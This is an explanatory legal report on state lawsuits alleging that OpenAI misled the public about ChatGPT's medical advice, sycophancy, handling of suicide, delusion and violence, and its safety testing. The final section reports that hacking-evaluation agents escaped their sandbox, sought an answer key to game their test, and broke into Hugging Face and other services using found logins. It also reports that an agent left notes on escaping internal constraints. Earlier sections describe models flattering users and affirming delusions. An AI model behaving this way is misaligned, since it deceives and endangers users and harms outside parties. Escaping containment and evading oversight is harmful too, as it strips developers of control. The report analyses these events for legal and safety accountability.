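| Suicide and violence | OpenAI trains its models to refuse self-harm instructions, and reviewers may refer imminent threats against others to the police | 26 August 2025, company blog |

"Best model yet" compares GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier models, so it could be true even if GPT-5 often gave bad medical advice. A promise of reliable advice without human oversight would be much easier to disprove. If no advertisement explicitly makes that promise, the states will have to show that consumers would infer it from the advertising as a whole.

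### Medical advice

Opsahl reports that Iowa supports its claim about missing warnings by citing a lawsuit from parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son he could safely combine certain drugs, and that he died as a result. The son, Sam Nelson of California, was 19 and legally an adult, so his death supports the wider claim even though news reports called him a teenager.

Other users have sued over medical advice on a different theory. A Florida man who says ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a similar suit under California law over advice on treating a man's mental health problems. A licensing claim could succeed even if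 OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT honestly. The attorneys general can use the same incidents as evidence of danger, but to prove deception, they must also connect them to something OpenAI said or concealed.

Individual cases can be hard to reconstruct. In 2025 doctors in Seattle reported on a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show exactly what ChatGPT told him.

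Estimates of how often the advice fails depend on what researchers measure. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos and colleagues had physicians grade chatbot answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians judged about 13% of the answers from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, unsafe, compared with about 5% for the best chatbot in the study. A 13% failure rate is hard to reconcile with a general promise of reliable medical advice.

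*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots helped people assess medical problems. In the study, 1,298 adults in Britain read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where to seek care. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the replies. OpenAI could therefore cite an accurate test score that is a poor guide to how well the product works for customers.

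The evidence is more favourable when a professional checks the output. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who used an OpenAI model as a safety check made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those who did not. This supports OpenAI's view that the technology can improve care, but it does not support the claim that there is "no need for human oversight", because a clinician made every decision.

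OpenAI answers that it told people about this limit. The GPT-5 announcement described ChatGPT as a partner in understanding results and preparing questions, not a replacement for a medical professional. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions, in January 2026, it said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment. These warnings appeared alongside the promotional claims, so they help OpenAI more than a line buried in its terms of use would. The states can reply that an advertisement showing someone acting on a diagnosis gives the opposite impression.

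### How a true average can mislead

A company can describe its product's average performance accurately and still mislead people about the cases they care about most. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot is asked a million health questions, 1% of them about emergencies, and it answers 99.5% of the routine questions well but only half of the emergency ones.

| Type of question | Number asked | Good answers | Success rate |
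|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990,000 | 985,050 | 99.5% |
| Emergency | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 990,050 | 99.0% |

The company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot answers 99% of health questions well. If the chatbot got every emergency wrong, the overall figure would still be 98.5%. Someone with chest pain who relied on the 99% figure would badly misjudge the risk.

The success rate for emergencies in this example is close to a real result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) used 60 written medical cases, with varied circumstances, to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within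 a day or two. The test did not involve real patients, and OpenAI has released several newer models since, so the 52% figure may not describe ChatGPT today, but it is still relevant to penalties for past conduct.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each asked one question and the invented proportions held, about 1.15 million people a week would get a poor answer in an emergency.

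A seller does not have to publish every way its product can fail. Doctors and telephone advice lines also miss emergencies, and a reasonable adult knows that no source of advice is perfect. But failing to disclose the product's failures is harder to defend if the company knew they were concentrated in the situations where they do the most damage, and if it used advertising to encourage people to rely on the product in those situations.

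In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test built with 262 physicians, which measured the worst of several answers to the same question as well as the average. The worst answers scored substantially lower. The states could use this result as evidence that OpenAI knew an average hid serious failures. OpenAI could respond that it didn't conceal the result, since it published it. The dispute would then be about whether a technical paper corrects the impression that ordinary customers get from an advertisement.

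### Sycophancy and imitated care

Training can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to please users rather than correct them. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and a developer trains a model to earn high ratings, the model may learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

The attorneys general were asking about this well before October. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for 42 states that covered sycophancy, advertising, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

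The best-documented example is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In a post on 2 May, it said that the updated model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

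The states can use OpenAI's admission that, in this episode, ChatGPT departed from the rule against flattery that the company had published two months earlier. But the faulty version was in general use for only a few days, and OpenAI publicly explained what went wrong. To support a claim that reaches back to 2022, the states need to show that the problem was serious in other versions too.

In November 2025, private plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). MLex was quoting a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, so the warnings themselves would be far better evidence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days after some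 complained that they missed its warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The states can argue that OpenAI kept selling a model whose manner it knew could harm some adults, though OpenAI can reply that it gave adults a choice they wanted.

The states also treat ChatGPT's manner as deceptive. Arizona says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to "feign human compassion". The states argue that this imitation earns users' trust, which ChatGPT then misuses by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

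Conduct can be a representation, so the argument doesn't fail merely because no advertisement says that ChatGPT cares about its users. Its strength depends on what the conduct would lead a reasonable adult to believe. An adult might take a warm, approving reply as a fair assessment of their idea. That mistake is more plausible than thinking that ChatGPT has human feelings, which few adults would believe because OpenAI sells it as software. If training for approval has made ChatGPT more likely to agree whatever the idea's merits, its agreement is weaker evidence that the idea is good than the user thinks.

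Experiments suggest that ordinary people make this mistake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The participants were not in crisis, which helps the states argue that sycophancy misleads adults in general.

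A link to sales would strengthen the consumer claim. In its earlier suit, Florida alleges that constant affirmation creates emotional dependence and ultimately pushes people towards paid subscriptions, according to Quartz (2026). Usage and subscription records could show whether heavily affirmed users were more likely to pay.

### Paranoia and delusions

The states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged paranoia and delusions. This claim depends heavily on sycophancy, because a person who holds a false belief may need someone to challenge it. Arizona alleges that symptoms worsened in people with psychological conditions, which is a more modest allegation, and easier to support, than that ChatGPT made healthy people psychotic.

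Much of the public evidence comes from the seven private lawsuits of November 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped file them, says they were brought for survivors of delusional disorders and for the families of people who died by suicide. It lists involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt among the survivors' injuries. Only one of the seven users, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, was a minor.

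One of the adults, Allan Brooks of Canada, spent three weeks in May 2025 discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had found a way to break the encryption that protects the internet. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it kept assuring him that he was not. His case is useful to the states because he asked ChatGPT to check his beliefs, and sycophancy makes such checks unreliable. He also says that he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI could not easily attribute his experience to an existing condition.

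OpenAI partly accepts the criticism. On 4 August 2025 it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, though it called these failures rare, and it introduced reminders to take breaks. In its reply to the October suits, OpenAI mentioned those reminders, parental controls and age-specific protections. Of these, only the reminders do much for adults, and they do not correct false beliefs.

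For the period before the August 2025 acknowledgement, the states can argue that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's safety without disclosing this problem. For the period after it, OpenAI can respond that it had disclosed the problem, and the states would have to argue that a blog post was not enough.

### Violence and suicide

The states dispute OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT limits its response to unsafe requests. The attorneys general allege that it has helped people plan attacks, including mass shootings, and coached others towards suicide. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints also cover failures to discourage violence, and that the states describe some of ChatGPT's safeguards as easy to get around.

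Arizona words the most serious claim cautiously, writing in the passage Kampmark quotes that "there have been allegations" that ChatGPT aided mass shooters. Iowa similarly cites lawsuits filed by families. An allegation in another lawsuit is not proof, so the states will need to obtain the conversations or rely on what those cases establish.

Florida's complaint cites two violent incidents, according to Quartz. One is a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT while preparing. The other is the deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the Florida State shooting, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm.

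That defence works best if each question looked innocent. Telling someone when a campus building is busiest does not break a promise to limit unsafe requests if nothing suggests an attack. The same answer is much harder to defend if the user has already described wanting to kill people. The states therefore need complete transcripts, including what the user said before asking.

OpenAI sometimes identifies dangerous users. After an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. The ban is evidence that limits existed. The later attack raises the separate question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which fits an unfairness claim better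 than a deception claim.

In a post on 26 August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT was supposed to direct suicidal users to professional help, but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The model might suggest a helpline at first and later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This weakness matters because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who died in July 2025, alleges that he talked to ChatGPT for hours on the night he died and that it encouraged him.

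### How many people may be at risk

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT, but it gave only percentages. The numbers of people below are calculated from those percentages and the 800 million weekly users that Altman had announced earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
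|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

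These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. In a 2023 federal survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Any product with 800 million users will reach many people in crisis. The estimates matter legally because they show what OpenAI knew. From October 2025 at the latest, the company could not reasonably treat a suicidal or delusional user as an unforeseeable exception.

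OpenAI released test results with the estimates. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so applying these failure rates to all users in distress would greatly exaggerate the number of bad answers. The improvement was substantial, but the 27% score is damaging because OpenAI had, for about two months, sold a version that usually failed the difficult mental health cases by the company's own standards.

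On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. The updated model was already in use, which supports the statement if "mitigate" means "reduce". Readers could also take the post to mean that the danger had largely passed. OpenAI published its estimates 13 days later, and users who read Altman's post may not have seen them.

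### Which claims depend on a vulnerable user

The claims about adults differ in who could have been misled. The table sets out what the states would need to overcome for each.

| Alleged deception | Who it could mislead | Main difficulty for the states |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable medical advice | Any adult with a health question | Showing that OpenAI promised reliability, not just improvement |
| Expert work without human oversight | Any adult who delegates a task | Showing that the advertising conveyed this despite warnings |
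| Agreeable manner | Any adult seeking an honest opinion, with greater danger for isolated or ill people | Identifying a false message in ChatGPT's tone |
| Safety for people prone to delusions | Mainly people with, or at risk of, mental illness | Connecting a general safety statement to this particular danger |
| Protection against suicide | People in crisis and those who care for them | Showing that OpenAI did not adequately disclose the weakness in long conversations |
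| Limits on help with violence | Users and the wider public | Showing a deceived consumer where the victim may never have used ChatGPT |

The medical claim is the strongest for adults in general. It concerns a common use of the product, researchers can measure the failures, and a confident answer could mislead a healthy, careful person. The tax and finance claims have similar strengths, although the states have less evidence of serious harm. The claim about critical thinking is weaker. In a 2025 survey of 319 office workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, but a survey of people's own impressions cannot show that AI caused the difference.

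The delusion and suicide claims involve more serious injuries but fit the reasonable-consumer test less well, because OpenAI did not generally advertise ChatGPT to people with psychosis. The states can partly address this by arguing that a reasonable adult would want to know about these dangers before choosing a chatbot, even without expecting to experience them. They can also use the same facts to support an unfairness claim.

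A victim's vulnerability can also increase the penalty even when the violation doesn't depend on it. If an Arkansas court found that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT's medical advice to everyone, the state could seek the ordinary penalty on behalf of any user. It could also seek the extra $10,000 that Stan describes if the person harmed was, for example, an elderly patient who followed the advice.

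## What the states say OpenAI misstated about safety testing

Unlike the claims about medical advice and flattery, the testing claim concerns what OpenAI did before it released the model. According to Fortune, the states say that harm to users and harm from rogue agents were foreseeable, and that OpenAI led people to think its testing was adequate while undermining safety for profit.

Users who get bad tax advice may eventually find out, but they can't tell whether testers had six months with a model or a week, so the public depends on what the developer says. This helps the states argue that statements about testing are material. Their case is harder because OpenAI made its most specific statements in documents for researchers and officials, and told ordinary customers mostly general things.

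### What OpenAI said, and to whom

In the table, a "fact" is a statement a court could check against records, a "promise" is a statement about what OpenAI would do later, and an "opinion" is a judgement such as "adequate".

| Date | What OpenAI said | Where, and for whom | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2023 | It tests rigorously and consults outside experts before releasing any new system | Company blog, for the general public | Fact, though "rigorously" is an opinion |
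| 16 May 2023 | It tests extensively before each release | Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee | Fact, though "extensively" is an opinion |
| 5 July 2023 | It will devote 20% of the computing power it has secured so far to the control of superintelligent AI, over four years | Company blog, largely for researchers it wanted to hire | Promise |
| 18 December 2023 | It will release a model only if the risk left after safeguards is medium or lower | First Preparedness Framework, for officials and specialists | Promise |
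| 13 May 2024 | It tested GPT-4o throughout training and found no more than medium risk | Launch announcement, for customers and the press | Fact |
| Before the July 2026 hack | It runs experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | Assurances to the public, by California's account | Fact |
| No date given | ChatGPT "puts safety first" | The public, by Nebraska's and West Virginia's accounts | Opinion |

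The statements the eight states challenge include the 2023 pledge on computing power, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The assurance about experimental tests comes from the California Attorney General's separate suit. KVSH's account of the Nebraska suit uses "safety first" to describe what OpenAI led the public to believe, so the state may have to infer that message from several statements. The other rows are public statements that fit the accusation, though the states may not quote them.

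Florida's earlier complaint shows how a state can attack a statement that is literally true. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports that the complaint opens with an image of an OpenAI blog post about working with experts and regularly updating its systems to reduce risks, followed by the words "Not so". OpenAI does consult experts and update its models, so Florida has to show that readers would take the post to mean that this work keeps the danger low, and that the work fails to do so.

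### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written procedure for finding out whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. Under the 2025 version, the company takes roughly these steps:

1. It tests what the model can do in three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself).
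2. It compares the results with two thresholds. A "High" model could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice to produce a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model could open a route that did not exist before.
3. It adds safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
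5. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A single suicide, delusion or poisoning falls far below that threshold, so a model could pass every test in the framework and still give the answers described in the complaints. OpenAI therefore cannot refute the claims about adults by showing that it followed the framework. It also made no promise in the framework to test for bad medical advice, so the states cannot treat the document as such a promise.

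The two versions differ in ways that bear on the lawsuits.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tested | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium risk or lower, after safeguards | For a High model, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
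| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may relax its own requirements, if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |

The part of the framework's first version closest to the states' complaints about ChatGPT's influence on users was persuasion, the ability to change what people believe. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour and its terms of use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also narrowed an earlier commitment to testing versions of its models that had received further specialised training, and had left this change out of its list of revisions.

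A company may change its rules, and announcing the change makes deception harder to prove. The states would have a stronger case if OpenAI had broken a rule that was still in force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had done so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for hacking. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A judge who agreed that it was ambiguous would be unlikely to call the release a clear breach. Consumer law may still hold OpenAI to the reading that makes its statement false, as it may with an ambiguous advertisement.

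By then the framework also had legal force in California. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and has barred them from making materially false statements about their compliance. Only California's attorney general can enforce that law, so the eight states have to bring claims over any broken commitment under their general consumer statutes.

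### What OpenAI discloses in system cards

A system card is a report in which OpenAI describes a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. In the card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's risk as medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas. It said more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had probed the model for weaknesses. It also warned that people might rely on GPT-4o emotionally. Early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, and OpenAI said the subject needed further study.

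That warning helps OpenAI, since the company told the public about one of the dangers the states accuse it of hiding. The dates help it less, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the card on 8 August, when people had already been using the model for almost three months. In February 2025 the company released deep research, a research tool, about three weeks before its card. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

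OpenAI's later additions to its safety tests show what the earlier tests lacked. In October 2025, fourteen months after the warning in the GPT-4o card, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It had made a similar admission in May 2025, when it explained that its checks before releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o had included no specific test for sycophancy.

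These admissions may help the states more than any report of a rushed launch, because they come from OpenAI, concern the behaviour described in the complaints, and don't depend on how long the testing lasted. OpenAI can answer that a careful developer adds tests as it learns, and that in 2024 there was no accepted way to measure emotional reliance. That is a fair defence of its conduct, but a weaker one of its public claim that testing was already rigorous.

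### The GPT-4o testing dispute

Florida makes the most specific allegation of hurried testing. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for flaws. Florida also alleges that the company's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed".

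Much of this was public before Florida sued. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the tests into a week to meet its launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some of the model's audio and video features to continue safety work. The allegation about Altman appeared in almost the same terms in an August 2025 lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Florida may therefore be repeating their claim, and it will need a witness or a document to prove it.

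The eight states accuse OpenAI more generally of rushing releases. If they want to rely on the GPT-4o release in particular, they will need the same evidence as Florida.

The states would also have to say which statement the short evaluation made false. The 2023 framework set no minimum length for a test. The best candidate is the launch announcement, in which OpenAI said it had run tests throughout GPT-4o's training. The announcement and the Washington Post's report could both be accurate if automated tests ran for months and people then had a week to test the finished model. If OpenAI's records show almost no testing before that week, the announcement was misleading.

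The disputed week of testing is also hard to connect to the injuries in the lawsuits, because it concerned catastrophic risks such as weapons and hacking. Another month of the same tests might have produced a better estimate of whether GPT-4o could help make a weapon, but it would probably not have revealed that the model would agree with a deluded user. To connect the rushed launch to those users, the states would have to show that the staff who asked for more time wanted to examine how the model interacted with people, or that OpenAI cut short other tests that examined this.

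Later reports suggest that GPT-4o was not an isolated case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models. Two years earlier, testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the tested and released versions were essentially identical. Automation could justify a shorter schedule for tests that a computer can score, but it helps less with problems that people discover by using a model for a long time, such as the dangers of long conversations.

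### Warnings and departures

In May 2024, days after GPT-4o launched, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led Superalignment, the team that was to receive the promised computing power. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. That October, it closed the team that advised on its readiness for more powerful AI when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026, it disbanded a team that was supposed to explain its safety mission.

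According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states rely on internal critics to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. A resignation is weak evidence of this, because people leave for many reasons and OpenAI moved much of the safety work to other teams. Leike's post is better evidence because he was responsible for the work he said the company neglected, but he did not say that OpenAI had skipped a particular test. Written warnings that named a risk and reached the people who approved a launch would be much stronger evidence. Several of the deception claims in Arkansas and Kansas require proof of knowledge, and the states may not be able to win those claims without such warnings.

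### Proving each kind of statement false

OpenAI's announcement that it tested GPT-4o throughout its training is the easiest kind of statement to disprove, because test results are dated and a court can order OpenAI to produce its records. The state does not need an expert to say how much testing is enough. Under federal law, which state judges may follow, a company that refers to tests in its advertising must have the level of evidence it claims. California's allegation about constant oversight is open to the same kind of proof, since it depends on whether OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

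The claim about the pledge of computing power is harder to prove. At common law, a broken promise is not fraud unless the speaker never meant to keep it, and a state would struggle to show what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023. Fortune magazine reported in May 2024 that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to 20%. But the pledge was to run for four years, until July 2027, and it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the date of the announcement. If that was 100 units, then on a literal reading OpenAI owed safety research 20 units over four years. If OpenAI went on to secure 1,000 units in all, it could keep the promise with 2% of the total, which could disappoint readers who remembered only "20%".

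The states could use consumer law to avoid the question of intent. A company that leaves a promise posted after abandoning it misleads new readers about what it does now, and the FTC has used this reasoning for decades against businesses that broke their own privacy policies. The states could argue that OpenAI's pledge no longer described its plans after it dissolved the team in May 2024. They would then have to explain why someone choosing a chatbot would care how OpenAI divided its computing power.

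"Safety first" is the hardest claim to disprove, and OpenAI will probably call it puffery. A company can sincerely put safety first and still release a flawed product. If Altman did overrule safety staff to keep to a launch date, that would be good evidence that safety did not come first on that occasion, but OpenAI could cite the features it held back from the same launch. A jury would have to judge the company's priorities as a whole.

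The states have a better chance if they treat the opinion as implying a fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court said that a company's stated belief that its contracts were lawful could mislead investors if, for example, the company had never consulted a lawyer. The decision concerned securities law, but its reasoning is easy to apply here. Someone who hears that a chatbot's testing is adequate will assume that the company tested for the main ways the chatbot might hurt users. If OpenAI had no standard test for emotional reliance, that assumption was wrong even if everyone at the company believed the testing was adequate.

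An older consumer case comes close to this. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders on its website for the antidepressant Prozac. The FTC alleged that Lilly's general assurances of privacy were deceptive because the company had not taken appropriate steps to honour them, including testing the email program internally before using it. Lilly settled in 2002, so no court ruled on the theory, but the case shows a regulator citing a lack of testing to argue that a broad assurance was deceptive. The states' argument is slightly weaker, because nobody knows how to test a chatbot for everything, whereas an email program can be checked in an afternoon.

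### The reply that OpenAI published the risks

OpenAI can argue that it hid nothing. Its system cards describe dangerous behaviour, failed tests and remaining weaknesses, often in more detail than other companies provide, and it published both versions of the Preparedness Framework, including the changes its critics dislike. In its public reply to the October suits, it also acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and said it would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

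The states will probably answer that ordinary users do not read system cards. A card can run to dozens of pages of test scores and technical terms, and nobody has to open it before using ChatGPT. It would do little to correct an advertisement, much like a disclaimer in small print. It would help OpenAI more against a claim that it misled business customers, who may well study a card before they buy.

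The same argument creates a problem for the states. If ordinary users do not read system cards, they do not read the Preparedness Framework either, and a false statement in it could not have misled them directly. The states therefore need statements that did reach consumers, such as launch announcements, interviews and the safety pages of OpenAI's website, or evidence that the technical claims reached a wider audience through news coverage. OpenAI's April 2023 blog post is more useful to them than anything in the framework, although it is less precise.

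OpenAI could disclose a risk without disclosing how carefully it had looked for that risk. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI said that people might grow attached to the model, but not that the launch had left its preparedness team short of time. If the states prove that safety staff objected and management overruled them, they can argue that OpenAI omitted a material fact. That argument would hold even for users who had read the whole card.

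## The "cyberhacking agents" allegation and the incidents behind it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The states' claims about rogue agents rest mainly on this breach.

### The phrase and the charge

The phrase "cyberhacking agents" comes from one of the eight complaints, but the Associated Press report that Fortune published attributes it only to "one lawsuit" and doesn't name the state. The reporters quote Idaho on "disturbing cyberattacks", but that doesn't show that Idaho also wrote "cyberhacking agents". The charge that OpenAI is "giving life to" rogue models is the reporters' paraphrase, not a quotation from a complaint.

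Accounts of what the agents allegedly did also differ. The Associated Press reports allegations that the agents hacked into other companies, lied to human users and wrote themselves new mission instructions. According to Carolino, four attorneys general said at the joint news conference that OpenAI had admitted its agents were hacking into companies and "arranging ways to lie" to users. Stanciuc also includes government systems among the targets. Bernard and Hendrix describe a broader concern about agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively or maliciously against the user's intention.

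These differences affect what the states would have to prove. An agent can arrange a way to lie without actually lying to anyone. To prove that an agent acted against a user's intention, the states would have to show that there was a user, and the Hugging Face breach involved no customer because OpenAI itself had set the task.

### The Hugging Face breach

The fullest early account from the states is a letter sent to Sam Altman on 3 August. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues reconstructed the events from news reports, OpenAI's statements and an interim technical report by Hugging Face. The California Attorney General added details in November, a month after the eight states sued.

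OpenAI was testing an agent powered by two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model the company described as "even more capable". OpenAI said the evaluation prompted the models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had therefore asked the models to hack, but inside an isolated test environment.

The agent ran without production classifiers, the automated filters that keep OpenAI's models from carrying out high-risk hacking. Removing them for a test like this is sensible, because otherwise OpenAI would partly be measuring how well the filters work. But without them, isolating the test environment became much more important. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added little protection at this stage, because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models.

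The test environment should have had no connection to the internet, but the agent exploited a software flaw to get out.

Once outside, the agent looked for an answer key so it could cheat on its own evaluation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task that the score should measure. Hugging Face hosts many datasets that developers use in testing, which may explain why the agent searched there. The attorneys general do not allege in the letter that the agent set out to damage Hugging Face or steal from its customers.

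The agent first took control of an exposed system at an infrastructure provider and used it to reach Hugging Face. In its interim report, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions". The agent also used four logins it found online to enter four other services, which are not named in the news report cited in the letter. It therefore affected at least five outside services or companies, or six if the infrastructure provider was not one of the four.

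The letter describes an intrusion of several days by a single agent. California puts it at roughly two and a half days and says hundreds of individual agents took part. The two descriptions are compatible, because a developer can run many copies of an agent at once and refer to the whole system as one agent. If California's figure and Hugging Face's count cover the same period, the agents took an average of nearly five actions a minute:

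- 2.5 days × 24 hours = 60 hours
- 17,000 actions ÷ 60 hours = about 283 an hour, or 4.7 a minute.

A human security team would struggle to follow an attack that fast without automated help, and OpenAI did not notice this one while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and reported it to the FBI. Reuters reported on 24 July, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for a week. California says OpenAI itself claims it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control.

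OpenAI's late discovery is among the best-supported facts in the case because the company's own account includes it. It is also more damaging than the escape. A careful developer might miss one unknown software flaw, but OpenAI had deliberately given the models a hacking task without their usual filters, so it had strong reason to watch them closely.

By the time of the August letter, OpenAI had published its own account of the incident, in which it acknowledged that its models had found and used publicly exposed login details on other services. In her announcement of the letter, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach and being vague about it.

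### Reported warnings before July

The attorneys general say that OpenAI had been warned. They cite three reports, all from Reuters:

- An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints.
- In some earlier tests of the models, monitoring systems had been disconnected.
- OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and they produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

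The notes sound the most alarming. A language model does not ordinarily remember one task when it begins another, but an agent can save a file for later agents to read. The file then becomes part of their input and may change what they do. Agents also leave notes for harmless reasons, such as recording their progress on a job, so the states need the text of these notes and evidence of whether any later agent used them.

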